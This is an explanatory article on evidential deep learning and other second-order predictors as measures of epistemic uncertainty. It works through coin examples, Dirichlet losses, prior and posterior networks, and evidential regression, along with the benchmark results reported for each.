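# Evidential deep learning and other second-order predictors as estimates of epistemic uncertainty

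## What a second-order prediction is

Evidential deep learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a neural network outputs both a prediction and a measure of how much evidence supports it. An ordinary image classifier returns one set of class probabilities, such as 80% cat and 20% dog. An evidential network returns a distribution over such sets, which should be narrow where the training data are enough to determine the probabilities and wide where they are not. Researchers use the width to flag unfamiliar inputs or to choose which examples to label next. In robotics, they also use it to assess learned dynamics models, which are fitted to data to predict a system's next state from its current state and the action taken. Researchers disagree about whether the width measures what its users think it does. The disagreement matters most when someone wants to base a safety certificate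 on the width, because such a certificate is a proof that a system stays within a safe region with at least a stated probability.

Suppose two forecasters each give a 50% chance of heads on the next toss of a coin. One has watched the coin land ten thousand times, with 5,000 heads. The other has never seen it. Their forecasts are equally good for a bet on the next toss. But if the coin then lands heads ten times in a row and both update by the rule worked out below, the first forecaster moves from 50% to 50.05% and the second to about 92%.

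The number 50% is a first-order prediction, which is a single probability distribution over outcomes. It doesn't show how the two forecasters differ. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) use the same coin to illustrate this in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. A belief spread evenly over every possible bias and a firm belief that the coin is fair both average to a heads probability of one half. A second-order prediction preserves the difference by giving either a distribution over first-order predictions or a set of first-order predictions. The set is usually a credal set, a convex set of probability distributions that the forecaster considers plausible, such as every heads probability from 0.4 to 0.6.

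Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) distinguish three levels: the outcome, the probability of the outcome, and the belief about that probability. The first two have true values, but the third does not, because no fact about a coin determines how uncertain a forecaster should be about its bias.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The experienced forecaster's uncertainty about the next toss is almost all aleatoric, meaning that it comes from randomness in the outcome and would remain even for somebody who knew the true distribution. The newcomer has that uncertainty too, plus epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge about the true distribution, which more data can reduce. "Aleatoric" comes from the Latin for dice and "epistemic" from the Greek for knowledge (*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, 2025). Hüllermeier and Waegeman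 illustrate purely epistemic uncertainty with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may say fifty-fifty, as with a coin, but looking the word up in a dictionary would remove the uncertainty.

As Hüllermeier and Waegeman acknowledge, a forecaster who must make a prediction now can mostly ignore the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The distinction becomes useful when the forecaster can decline to answer or collect more data, since more data reduces only epistemic uncertainty.

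The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model, though. Someone who knew the exact physical state of a tossed coin could predict the landing with better than even odds, so part of what looked like chance was ignorance of the physics. Similarly, in classification, two classes can overlap on one measured feature but separate cleanly once a second is added. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, give radioactive decay as an exception, because in standard quantum mechanics no richer model removes its randomness. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) raises the more basic problem that the field uses these two words for many concepts and different researchers use them differently.

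The definition of epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty "which more data can reduce" also needs a qualification. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives an example with two inputs and a hidden fair bit. All the training data lie at the first input, where the labels are coin flips independent of the bit. At the second input, the label equals the bit. However much training data a learner collects, it remains just as uncertain about the second input. A single label observed there would remove all of that uncertainty, so none of it is due to chance. The definition therefore holds only when the additional data come from the relevant inputs, which is a real restriction for a machine that has to act in places it has not visited.

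### The coin, worked exactly

For a coin with an unknown heads probability θ, the usual second-order distribution is the Beta distribution. It has two positive parameters, a and b, and its density is proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1). Beta(1, 1) gives every θ from 0 to 1 the same density, which is a common way to represent total ignorance. Bayes' rule multiplies the density by θ for each head and by (1−θ) for each tail, so each head adds 1 to a and each tail adds 1 to b. A belief that starts as Beta(1, 1) is therefore exactly Beta(1 + heads, 1 + tails) after any run of tosses.

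The mean m of a Beta distribution is a/(a+b) and its variance is m(1−m)/(a+b+1). After 9 heads in 10 tosses, the belief is Beta(10, 2), with mean 0.83 and standard deviation 0.103. After 900 heads in 1,000, it is Beta(901, 101), with mean 0.90 and standard deviation 0.0095. A hundred times the data makes the standard deviation about eleven times smaller, close to the factor of ten given by the square-root rule. A method's epistemic uncertainty is faithful if its size, and not only its ranking of inputs, matches what the learner does not know. Any faithful method should reproduce this shrinkage, at least on a problem this simple.

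The answer depends on the starting belief. Haußmann and colleagues start instead from Beta(2, 2), which leans mildly towards fairness, and toss a simulated coin whose heads probability is 0.35. After one toss the belief has barely changed, and after 10,000 it is tightly concentrated near 0.35. For the coin with 9 heads in 10, starting from Beta(2, 2) would give a mean of 0.79 instead of 0.83. With 900 heads in 1,000, the two means would differ by less than 0.001.

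With more than two classes, the Dirichlet distribution replaces the Beta. It is a distribution over class-probability vectors and has one positive parameter per class. *Prior and Posterior Networks* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2021), a survey of evidential methods, shows that the update is the same, with the number of observations of each class added to that class's parameter. Someone who begins with (1, 1, 1) for cat, dog and fox and then sees six cats and two dogs ends with (7, 3, 1). The predicted probability of a cat is 7/11. The sum of the parameters, here 11, is the pseudo-count, which users read as the number of observations behind the prediction, although three of these eleven came from the starting belief. Dirichlet distributions with parameters (1, 1, 1) and (1000, 1000, 1000) both predict one third for each class and differ only in their pseudo-counts, which are 3 and 3000.

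All of this is easy for a coin because every toss is evidence about the same probability. A classifier's dataset rarely contains the same image twice, so there is usually at most one label per input, which is not enough to determine a probability. Bengs and colleagues describe the usual solution, which is to assume that nearby inputs have similar probabilities and use their labels too. But the number of observations behind a prediction then depends on how close an input must be for its label to count, so counting the examples in the dataset doesn't give that number.

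### Putting a number on the spread

Standard deviation is one measure of epistemic uncertainty. Another, very common in this literature, is mutual information, which is calculated from entropy. Entropy is the sum of −p log p over the outcomes. It is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, a fair coin has an entropy of 0.693 nats.

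The calculation has three steps. Average all the first-order predictions in the second-order distribution and take the entropy of the average: this is the total uncertainty. Next take the entropy of each first-order prediction separately and average those: this is the expected entropy, which stands for the aleatoric part. The difference between the two is the mutual information between the outcome and the unknown probability, or how much one more outcome would tell the forecaster about that probability. The closed formulas in Ulmer and colleagues' survey give these values for the coin:

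| Tosses seen | Belief | Standard deviation | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Beta(1, 1) | 0.289 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| 9 heads in 10 | Beta(10, 2) | 0.103 | 0.451 | 0.412 | 0.038 |
| 900 heads in 1,000 | Beta(901, 101) | 0.0095 | 0.327 | 0.326 | 0.0005 |
| 5,000 heads in 10,000 | Beta(5001, 5001) | 0.005 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.00005 |

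The first and last rows are the two forecasters from the beginning. They have the same total entropy, but their mutual information differs by a factor of nearly four thousand. The newcomer knows nothing about the coin, yet only 0.193 of the newcomer's 0.693 is in the epistemic column. This is because most biases the coin might have would leave the next toss uncertain even if the newcomer knew the bias.

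Mutual information measures disagreement among the candidates, which not everyone equates with ignorance. Suppose a trick coin has either two heads or two tails, with even odds on each. Its mutual information is 0.693, the maximum for a two-outcome problem and over three times the newcomer's, even though only two candidates are left. *Position* (2025), a critique of the aleatoric–epistemic split, contrasts this view with a proposed system of axioms in which epistemic uncertainty falls as the set of possible models shrinks. Under those axioms, the trick coin scores close to zero. Evidential methods don't share a single measure either. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) lists papers that use pseudo-counts, mutual information, variance and entropy. Two methods can therefore give the same input different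 uncertainty scores simply because they measure different things.

### Scoring predictions and spotting unfamiliar inputs

First-order predictions can be evaluated with proper scoring rules, which are well understood. A scoring rule is a loss that compares a forecast with what happened. It is proper if a forecaster minimizes expected loss by reporting their true belief, and strictly proper if no other report does as well.

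The Brier score for two outcomes is the squared gap between the forecast and the result, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. If the true chance of heads is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is p(1−p) + (q−p)², which is smallest at q = p. When the true chance is 0.7, forecasting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, while forecasting 0.5 or 0.9 gives 0.25. Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, is also strictly proper. It penalizes misplaced certainty much more heavily, because the loss is infinite if the actual outcome was given a probability of 0. The absolute gap between forecast and result is not strictly proper. Under that loss, a forecaster who believes the chance is 0.7 does best to announce 1, which has an expected loss of 0.30, compared with 0.42 for announcing 0.7.

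Training classifiers on losses like these is a large part of why their probabilities can be meaningful. But the rules score only the first level, so the two forecasters who say 50% receive the same score on the next toss however it lands.

Much of the evidence for second-order methods comes from another test, detecting out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those the model trained on. An experimenter might train a network on handwritten digits, then mix in photographs of clothing and check whether the reported uncertainty is higher on the clothing. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs flagged against the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged as the uncertainty threshold varies. The area equals the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar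 one, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If three familiar inputs score 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.04 and 0.30, the unfamiliar input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

Multiplying all five scores by a thousand leaves the AUROC at 0.83. Jürgens and colleagues point out that tasks of this kind need only relative uncertainty. A network could therefore get a perfect AUROC even if its uncertainty estimates were the wrong size at every input.

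### Why one forward pass is attractive

Before evidential networks, the main ways to get a second-order prediction from deep learning were Bayesian neural networks and ensembles. A Bayesian neural network puts a probability distribution on its weights and updates it on the data. Each draw of weights gives one first-order prediction, and many draws give a distribution of predictions. The exact update is intractable for deep networks, so practitioners approximate it. Monte Carlo dropout, an approximation that takes little compute, switches off random parts of the network at each run. Ensembles are simpler. Practitioners train several networks from different random starting weights and treat their predictions as the sample.

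Ensembles, dropout and Bayesian networks need extra compute because they repeat training, evaluation or both. For neural networks that stand in for engineering simulations, *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) counts five trainings, five stored models and five evaluations per case for an ensemble of five. Dropout needs one training but 20 passes per case. Estimates of the spread from such small samples are also noisy, by about 35% with five members and 16% with 20 passes. *Bayesian Neural Networks versus deep ensembles for uncertainty quantification* (2025) timed models of the forces between atoms on a test set. The whole ensemble took 0.03 seconds, while Bayesian networks that drew 20 samples of weights took 0.64 or 0.71 seconds. An ensemble can thus be fast in absolute terms, but its compute and memory grow in proportion to the number of members, which *Is BatchEnsemble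 a Single Model?* (2026) calls impractical for real-time systems. The same paper tests a less demanding design, whose members share most of their weights, and finds that it behaves much like a single network.

The extra computation also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Haußmann and colleagues fitted a Bayesian network, an ensemble and two other methods to a one-dimensional curve. Inside the range of the training data, the prediction intervals contained the true values about as often as they should. When the test included points outside that range, this was no longer true for any of the four methods. Young proves that, in a simplified setting where every ensemble member fits the training data exactly, the spread among members is noise left over from the random starting weights, and a training setting fixes its scale. Ensembles are therefore an alternative to evidential networks and a common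 benchmark for them, but they can't substitute for the exact answer that can be calculated in the coin example.

An evidential network needs only one set of weights and one forward pass, which Ulmer and colleagues give as a main attraction of the approach. Its last layer outputs Dirichlet parameters instead of class probabilities, and formulas then give the mean, the spread and the mutual information. But the network has no tosses to count, so its designers need a training loss that gets it to output something like Beta(10, 2) at one input and Beta(901, 101) at another, from at most one label at each.

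## The case for evidential classification

The best-known loss for this purpose comes from Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*. To illustrate a failure of ordinary classifiers, they trained LeNet, a small image classifier, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and then gave it a picture of a 1 at different rotations. LeNet classified the picture as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, with high probability in both cases. An ordinary classifier has no separate output for "I do not know". The closest it can get is an even split between the classes, which is also the correct prediction for a coin that ten thousand tosses have shown to be fair.

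Ensembles and dropout can tell those cases apart, but Sensoy and colleagues wanted a method that needs only one pass. *Evidential Deep Learning* (2023), a paper on Earth-system science, presents the approach as a compromise between ensembles and Bayesian networks, with an output that describes the whole distribution of predictions rather than the partial sample an ensemble gives.

### From evidence to vacuity

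An ordinary classifier ends in a softmax, which turns the network's raw outputs into positive numbers that sum to 1. Sensoy and colleagues replace it with a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. This gives one non-negative number per class, which they call the evidence for that class. Adding 1 to each gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. The added ones correspond to the even starting belief in the coin example, and the evidence corresponds to the tosses. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) replaces the ReLU with softplus, a smooth function that never reaches exactly zero, and keeps the rest of the construction the same.

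Let K be the number of classes and S the pseudo-count. Each class gets a belief mass equal to its evidence divided by S. The belief masses add to less than 1, and the remainder, K/S, is usually called vacuity. With no evidence, S equals K and the vacuity is 1.

Take two predictions for three classes:

| | Dirichlet (9, 2, 1) | Dirichlet (90, 20, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 8, 1, 0 | 89, 19, 9 |
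| Pseudo-count S | 12 | 120 |
| Mean class probabilities | 0.750, 0.167, 0.083 | 0.750, 0.167, 0.083 |
| Belief masses | 0.667, 0.083, 0 | 0.742, 0.158, 0.075 |
| Vacuity K/S | 0.25 | 0.025 |

A softmax classifier would output the same thing in both cases. The vacuity differs by a factor of ten because the pseudo-count does.

The vocabulary comes from subjective logic, a formal system for reasoning from incomplete evidence. It builds on Dempster–Shafer theory, in which someone can assign belief to a whole set of possibilities without dividing it among them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) notes that every opinion about a choice among several classes corresponds to exactly one Dirichlet distribution, and vice versa. So vacuity, the share of the pseudo-count that comes from the starting belief, carries no information beyond the pseudo-count.

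Vacuity also does not depend on which classes the evidence supports. A Dirichlet with parameters (4, 4, 4) has a vacuity of 0.25, the same as (9, 2, 1), even though it gives all three classes equal probability. This is deliberate, because a scrawl that could be a 4 or a 9 should produce plenty of evidence for both, and so an uncertain prediction with low vacuity. A photograph of a shoe should produce hardly any evidence for either.

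### The loss

Each training image comes with one label, which Sensoy and colleagues write as a vector y with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. For a single first-order prediction p, the squared error is the sum of (y_k − p_k)² over the classes, which is the Brier score extended to more than two outcomes. An evidential network outputs a distribution over p, so they average the squared error over that distribution. The average of a squared gap equals the square of the average gap plus the variance, which gives, for each class,

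E[(y_k − p_k)²] = (y_k − m_k)² + m_k(1 − m_k)/(S + 1).

Here m_k is the mean probability of class k, and the last term is the variance of a Dirichlet, which has the same form as the Beta variance. Summing over the classes gives a loss that can be computed exactly, without sampling.

Suppose the first class is correct. For (9, 2, 1), the error part is 0.097 and the variance part is 0.031, for a total of 0.128. For (90, 20, 10), the error part is the same but the variance part is 0.003, so the total is about 0.10. More evidence in the same proportions therefore lowers this loss whichever class is correct. Critics later cited this property against evidential learning.

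Sensoy and colleagues prove that the error part of the formula is always larger than the variance part, which they take to mean that fitting the labels has priority over narrowing the distribution. They also prove that the error part falls when the correct class gains evidence or when the wrong class with the most evidence loses some.

"Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty" compares squared error with two other losses. One is the log loss of the mean prediction, log S − log α_y, where α_y is the Dirichlet parameter of the correct class and S is the sum of the parameters over all classes. The other is the log loss averaged over the Dirichlet, ψ(S) − ψ(α_y), where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large numbers. Both produced excessively high belief masses and less stable performance than squared error, so the paper uses squared error.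 It gives no theoretical explanation for the difference and leaves that question to later work.

### The penalty on misleading evidence

A network trained on squared error alone can still produce evidence for wrong classes. In Sensoy and colleagues' example, a large circular stroke is a good sign of a 0, but it also appears in some 6s. If such 6s are rare in the training data, weakening the link between the stroke and the class 0 would increase the error on the 0s more than it reduced the error on the 6s, so training keeps the link. Sensoy and colleagues would prefer the total evidence to shrink towards zero for an image that the network can't classify correctly.

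They therefore add a penalty. They reset the correct class's parameter in the predicted Dirichlet to 1 and compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the result to the flat Dirichlet (1, ..., 1). KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical. Because of the reset, evidence for the correct class is not penalized.

For the prediction (9, 2, 1) with the first class correct, the reset gives (1, 2, 1) and a penalty of 0.27. If the second class were correct, the reset would give (9, 1, 1) and a penalty of 2.12. For (90, 20, 10) with the first class correct, the reset gives (1, 20, 10) and a penalty of 2.83, because the two wrong classes have much more evidence. At full weight, this penalty is far larger than the 0.03 reduction in variance from the larger pseudo-count. The penalty, not the squared error, therefore discourages the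 network from scaling up all its evidence together.

The regularization weight λ sets how strongly the penalty pulls predictions towards the flat distribution. Sensoy and colleagues increase λ gradually, a procedure called annealing. In epoch t, the t-th pass through the dataset, λ is the smaller of 1 and t/10, so it rises from 0.1 in the first epoch to 1 in the tenth. Early in training, the network misclassifies many images that it will later get right, and a full penalty at that stage could push the evidence for all of them to zero before the network had learned anything about them.

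### What Sensoy and colleagues found

The evidential network lost little accuracy. On MNIST it classified 99.3% of test digits correctly, the same as an ensemble, compared with 99.5% for dropout. On five of the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, it reached 83%, compared with 84% for dropout, 79% for the ensemble and 76% for an ordinary network. When the experimenters let it decline to answer if its vacuity exceeded a threshold, accuracy on the remaining images rose as they lowered the threshold, eventually reaching 100%.

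They then tested the networks on unfamiliar images. Those trained on digits received letters from the notMNIST dataset, and those trained on dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks received the other five CIFAR-10 classes, such as cats and airplanes. In both tests, the evidential network's predictions were closer to maximum entropy than those of the dropout, ensemble and Bayesian networks. It was also less confident than the others when it misclassified adversarial images, which are altered slightly to cause errors. The dropout network was the most accurate on the adversarial digits but was confident in its mistakes.

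To compare the methods on equal terms, Sensoy and colleagues measured the entropy of the mean class probabilities in these tests, a first-order quantity, rather than vacuity. Evidential training flattened the class probabilities on unfamiliar images, which is useful, but the results don't show whether the pseudo-count was right.

### Prior networks

A few months earlier, Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, had taken a more direct approach. They chose in advance which Dirichlet the network should output for each kind of input, and trained it to do so. A clear image of a cat should give a sharp distribution near certainty for cat. An image that is ambiguous between two classes should give a sharp distribution centered between them, and an unfamiliar input should give a flat one. They call the uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs distributional,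 because it comes from a mismatch between the training data and the test data.

They point out that a softmax classifier's output is already the mean of a Dirichlet, if the Dirichlet's parameters are taken to be the exponentials of the network's raw outputs. But the ordinary training loss depends only on this mean, so something else has to determine the pseudo-count.

In a prior network, the designer sets the target pseudo-count for training images by hand. Malinin and Gales used 1,000 for MNIST and 100 for CIFAR-10, with nearly all of it on the labeled class. They also trained the network on out-of-distribution images, with the flat Dirichlet as the target. For MNIST, they generated these images with a simple statistical model of digits, adjusted to produce samples at the edge of the real data. For CIFAR-10, they used CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of different objects.

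The resulting networks were good at detecting unfamiliar images, including kinds absent from their training data. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers from Google Street View (SVHN) as the unfamiliar data, the prior network reached an AUROC of 0.985, compared with 0.908 for an ordinary network and 0.906 for dropout. On TinyImageNet, whose photographs look more like those in CIFAR-10, the figures were 0.946, 0.887 and 0.892. The prior network was slightly less accurate at classification, with an error rate of 8.5% against 8.0% for the ordinary network.

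One of their experiments shows that the results can depend heavily on the uncertainty measure. They added heavy noise to MNIST in both training and testing, then tested how well the network could separate noisy digits from noisy characters of other alphabets. Mutual information gave an AUROC of 0.223, much worse than guessing. Differential entropy, which applies the entropy formula to the Dirichlet density itself and is highest when the density is flat, gave 0.998 for the same network.

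### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence is not symmetric, and the direction turned out to matter. Malinin and Gales's 2018 networks minimized the forward divergence, from the target to the prediction. Their 2019 paper, *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, explains why this goes wrong when classes overlap.

Suppose an image in a two-class problem is equally likely to belong to either class. The target might be Beta(101, 1) when the label is the first class and Beta(1, 101) when it is the second. Over many such images, minimizing the forward KL divergence amounts to fitting one Beta distribution to an equal mixture of these targets. The mixture has peaks near 0 and 1, and forward KL heavily penalizes a prediction that puts almost no density where the target has some. The best fit is about Beta(0.21, 0.21), which has most of its density near 0 and 1 and a pseudo-count of only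 0.42. After training on many such images, the network should output a distribution concentrated around 0.5, with a high pseudo-count, but its pseudo-count is lower than that of the flat Beta(1, 1).

Reverse KL, from the prediction to the target, avoids the problem. The average of the two losses is then smallest when the prediction's parameters are the average of the targets' parameters. Here that gives Beta(51, 51), which has a sharp peak at one half, as the designers wanted for an ambiguous image. Its pseudo-count of 102 still comes entirely from the hand-chosen targets and would be the same however many such images were in the training data.

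Switching to reverse KL also improved accuracy. Without an extra cross-entropy term in the loss, forward KL gave a 14.7% error rate on CIFAR-10, compared with 7.5% for reverse KL, 8.0% for an ordinary network and 6.6% for an ensemble of five. Reverse KL still detected SVHN well, with an AUROC of 0.982 compared with 0.895 for the ensemble.

The results on CIFAR-100 were much less consistent. Malinin and Gales trained the CIFAR-100 network with TinyImageNet as its out-of-distribution data. The network separated CIFAR-100 perfectly from LSUN, a dataset of scenes, where the ensemble scored 0.856. Against CIFAR-10 it scored only 0.578, barely better than guessing, while the ensemble scored 0.765. Malinin and Gales blame the classifier's limited accuracy and the choice of out-of-distribution training data, rather than the loss. They may be right, but their explanation implies that the uncertainty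 estimates depend on someone choosing suitable out-of-distribution data for training.

### Posterior Networks

In *Posterior Network*, Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) object mainly to this dependence. Designers usually don't have examples of the unfamiliar inputs a system will receive, and no finite set of examples can represent everything outside the training data. They add that nothing limits a prior network's pseudo-count on inputs away from its training examples. Summed over all possible inputs, the pseudo-count can greatly exceed the number of observations in the dataset.

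Their solution is to make evidence scarce. A Posterior Network works in four steps:

1. An encoder network turns the input into a short list of numbers, which is a point in a low-dimensional feature space.
2. For each class, a normalizing flow gives the density of that class's training data at this point. A normalizing flow is a flexible model of a probability density whose total is always exactly 1.
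3. The network multiplies each density by the number of training examples in that class. The product is the evidence for the class.
4. It adds 1 to each, as in Sensoy and colleagues' network, to get the Dirichlet parameters.

A network trained on 5,000 images each of cats and dogs might assign a point a cat density of 0.002 and a dog density of 0.0002. Multiplying each density by 5,000 gives evidence of 10 for cat and 1 for dog, and adding 1 to each gives a Dirichlet with parameters (11, 2). Far from both groups, the densities are almost zero, so the Dirichlet is close to (1, 1), even though the network was trained without unfamiliar images. Each density integrates to 1, so the evidence for cats over the whole feature space integrates to 5,000. Charpentier and colleagues call this fixed total a certainty budget. Raising the evidence near the training data therefore lowers it elsewhere.

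The budget makes the evidence look more like a count than in the earlier designs, but the evidence still depends on how widely the encoder spreads the data. If the encoder spread the same data over twice the volume, the density at each point would halve, and so would the evidence, with no change in what the data contain.

Charpentier and colleagues train with the log loss averaged over the Dirichlet, ψ(S) − ψ(α_y), minus the entropy of the Dirichlet multiplied by 0.00001. The entropy term slightly favors wider distributions. They call the first term uncertain cross-entropy, and it is one of the losses that Sensoy and colleagues rejected.

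They measured detection by the area under the precision–recall curve. Like AUROC, it depends only on how the inputs are ranked, but it has no fixed value for random guessing. On Sensorless Drive, a dataset of electric-motor measurements, they held out two classes. The Posterior Network scored 0.887, compared with 0.506 for an ensemble and 0.381 for a reverse-KL prior network. Without the normalizing flows that model density, the Posterior Network's score fell to 0.312, so its detection performance depended mostly on them.

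They also ran a test that ought to be easy, giving networks images with pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of the 0 to 1 used in training. Among networks trained on MNIST, the Posterior Network scored 1.00. A prior network trained with random noise as its out-of-distribution data scored about 0.09, meaning it was more confident on the out-of-range images than on real digits.

The comparison put prior networks at a disadvantage, because they mostly had only random noise as examples of unfamiliar data. When Charpentier and colleagues gave one of them clothing images from FashionMNIST as examples, it detected other clothing images perfectly, slightly better than the Posterior Network's 0.972. On Japanese characters, it scored 0.781, compared with 0.946 for the Posterior Network. This supports their complaint, because a prior network does well on the kind of novelty its designers anticipated.

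### Natural Posterior Networks

A Posterior Network needs one density model per class and can only classify. *Natural Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues, 2021) removes both restrictions. A linear layer predicts the class probabilities, and a single density model for all the training data gives the amount of evidence, n. The network then combines its prediction with a fixed prior, weighting each by the evidence behind it. The same method works for numerical measurements and counts, with other distributions in place of the Dirichlet.

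With three classes, the starting belief is one third for each, with a weight of 3. Suppose the predicted probabilities are 0.9, 0.1 and 0. With n = 9, the Dirichlet parameters are (9.1, 1.9, 1), and the first class has a mean probability of 0.76. With n = 0.3, they are (1.27, 1.03, 1), and that mean falls to 0.38. Far from the data, n is small, so the output returns to the starting belief.

Charpentier and colleagues prove a version of this last claim. For a ReLU encoder, and under mild conditions on the encoder and the density model, the evidence shrinks to zero as almost any input is multiplied by a larger and larger number. This is an advantage over ordinary ReLU networks, which tend to become more confident as the input grows. However, the guarantee does not cover moderately unfamiliar inputs. Image pixels have a limited range, so no photograph is far away in the sense of the theorem.

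They also acknowledge that the encoder keeps only the features that help with its task. A network trained to classify objects by shape may not represent color, in which case it would probably fail to detect a change in color.

The total evidence in a Natural Posterior Network is also a constant, no longer the number of training examples. Charpentier and colleagues scale it with the dimension of the feature space because this worked better in practice. Interpreting n as a number of observations is therefore harder to justify than in the 2020 design.

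The results were roughly level with those of the best single-pass methods. On Sensorless Drive, the Natural Posterior Network scored 0.795 for the held-out classes, below the older Posterior Network's 0.926 but far above an ensemble's 0.326. When trained on CIFAR-10, it scored 0.778 for detecting SVHN and 0.769 for detecting photographs of celebrities, compared with 0.825 and 0.742 for an ordinary ensemble. An ensemble of Natural Posterior Networks beat both, with 0.832 and 0.821, but it needs more than one pass.

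### What a defender can claim

The claim about computational overhead is the most secure, because the methods add little to an ordinary network. One of the normalizing flows in the 2020 Posterior Network has 80 parameters per class, while VGG16, one of the encoders in the same experiments, has 138 million. Prior networks do require extra work from the designer, who has to find out-of-distribution data.

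Defenders also claim that the uncertainty ranks inputs usefully, which is enough for someone choosing which images to send to a human expert. The original papers support this with results on handwritten digits, photographs and motor measurements, where the methods often beat dropout and ensembles by large margins. These results date from 2018 to 2021 and come from small datasets, and later benchmarks are less favorable. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) rank both Sensoy's network and the Posterior Network among the worst methods for detecting clearly unfamiliar images when ImageNet is the familiar data.

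The most ambitious claim is that the output has a Bayesian meaning. On this reading, the network supplies imaginary observations for each input, and the Dirichlet is exactly the posterior, the belief that Bayes' rule gives someone who starts from a flat belief and sees those observations. Vacuity and mutual information would then mean the same for a photograph as for a coin. As further support, Charpentier and colleagues note that when the entropy term in their loss has a weight of 1, the loss matches a standard objective for approximating Bayesian posteriors, and its ideal solution is the true posterior.

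The update is the same addition as in the coin example, so the number of imaginary observations is the part that needs defending. The theoretical argument doesn't directly cover the 2020 network that Charpentier and colleagues tested, because they trained it with an entropy weight of 0.00001 instead of 1, having found that performance was fairly insensitive to the weight. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, go further and argue that losses of this family pull each output towards a target that doesn't depend on the size of the dataset.

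## The case for evidential regression, and the ambiguity in its loss

A model of a physical system usually has to predict numbers, such as the angle of a robot's joint a tenth of a second from now, rather than pick from a fixed list of answers as a classifier does. Predicting numbers is called regression. *Deep Evidential Regression* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known evidential method for it.

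### Four outputs instead of one

An ordinary regression network outputs one number. A common extension outputs two, the mean and variance of a Gaussian, and learns both by making the training labels as likely as possible. The variance captures aleatoric uncertainty, such as sensor noise, but doesn't measure how well the data determine the mean. Amini and colleagues therefore treat the mean μ and the variance σ² as unknown, like the coin's heads probability, and their network outputs a distribution over both.

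This is the normal-inverse-gamma distribution, which does the job that the Dirichlet does in classification. To sample from it, one draws σ² from an inverse-gamma distribution with parameters α and β, then draws μ from a Gaussian with center γ and variance σ²/ν. The network has one output for each of the four parameters:

- γ is the best guess of the mean, and so the prediction.
- ν is the number of imaginary observations behind that guess.
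- α does the same for the variance, which rests on 2α imaginary observations.
- β sets the scale of the variance.

The aleatoric variance is the average of σ², which equals β/(α−1). The epistemic variance is the variance of μ, which equals β/(ν(α−1)), or the aleatoric variance divided by ν.

These formulas give sensible answers for repeated measurements of the same quantity. For each measurement, Bayes' rule adds 1 to ν and one half to α, and β grows with the squared deviations. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3, the aleatoric variance settles near 9 and the epistemic variance is close to 9/n after n measurements. The epistemic standard deviation is about 0.3 after 100 measurements and 0.03 after 10,000, the same square-root shrinkage as for the coin. But a network usually has only one label per input, so it has to learn ν through its training loss.

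### The likelihood and the penalty

Averaging the Gaussian over every possible μ and σ² gives a Student-t distribution for the label, a bell curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian. It is centered at γ, with squared width β(1+ν)/(να) and 2α degrees of freedom. As α grows, the tails thin and the curve approaches a Gaussian. The main term of the loss is the negative logarithm of the curve's height at the observed label.

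Amini and colleagues also wanted a penalty on misleading evidence, but the one from classification does not carry over. Sensoy and colleagues pull predictions towards the flat Dirichlet, which stands for no evidence. The KL divergence to a normal-inverse-gamma distribution with no evidence is undefined. Amini and colleagues tried a tiny amount of evidence in place of zero, but the results were so sensitive to the amount that no penalty weight gave the effect they wanted. They settled on something simpler, the size of the error multiplied by the evidence:

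λ × |y − γ| × (2ν + α).

With λ = 0.01 and α = 2, a prediction that misses by 2 incurs a penalty of 0.44 if ν is 10, but only 0.08 if ν is 1. A prediction that misses by 0.1 incurs a penalty of about 0.02 even with ν at 10. The network can therefore assign high evidence with little penalty wherever it is accurate. According to Amini and colleagues, setting λ to zero produces overconfidence and setting it too high inflates the uncertainty. They name tuning λ as one of the method's main limitations.

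### The original tests

Amini and colleagues began with the curve y = x³ plus noise, training on x between −4 and 4 and testing between −6 and 6. The epistemic uncertainty was low inside the training range and grew outside it. When they reduced λ, the uncertainty outside the range fell towards zero.

They next compared the method with dropout, using five samples, and ensembles, using five members, on nine standard datasets. Its log likelihood was the best or statistically tied for best on all nine, and it ran in about a quarter to a third of the time. Its predictions were not always the most accurate. On the concrete dataset, its typical error was 5.85, compared with 5.23 for dropout.

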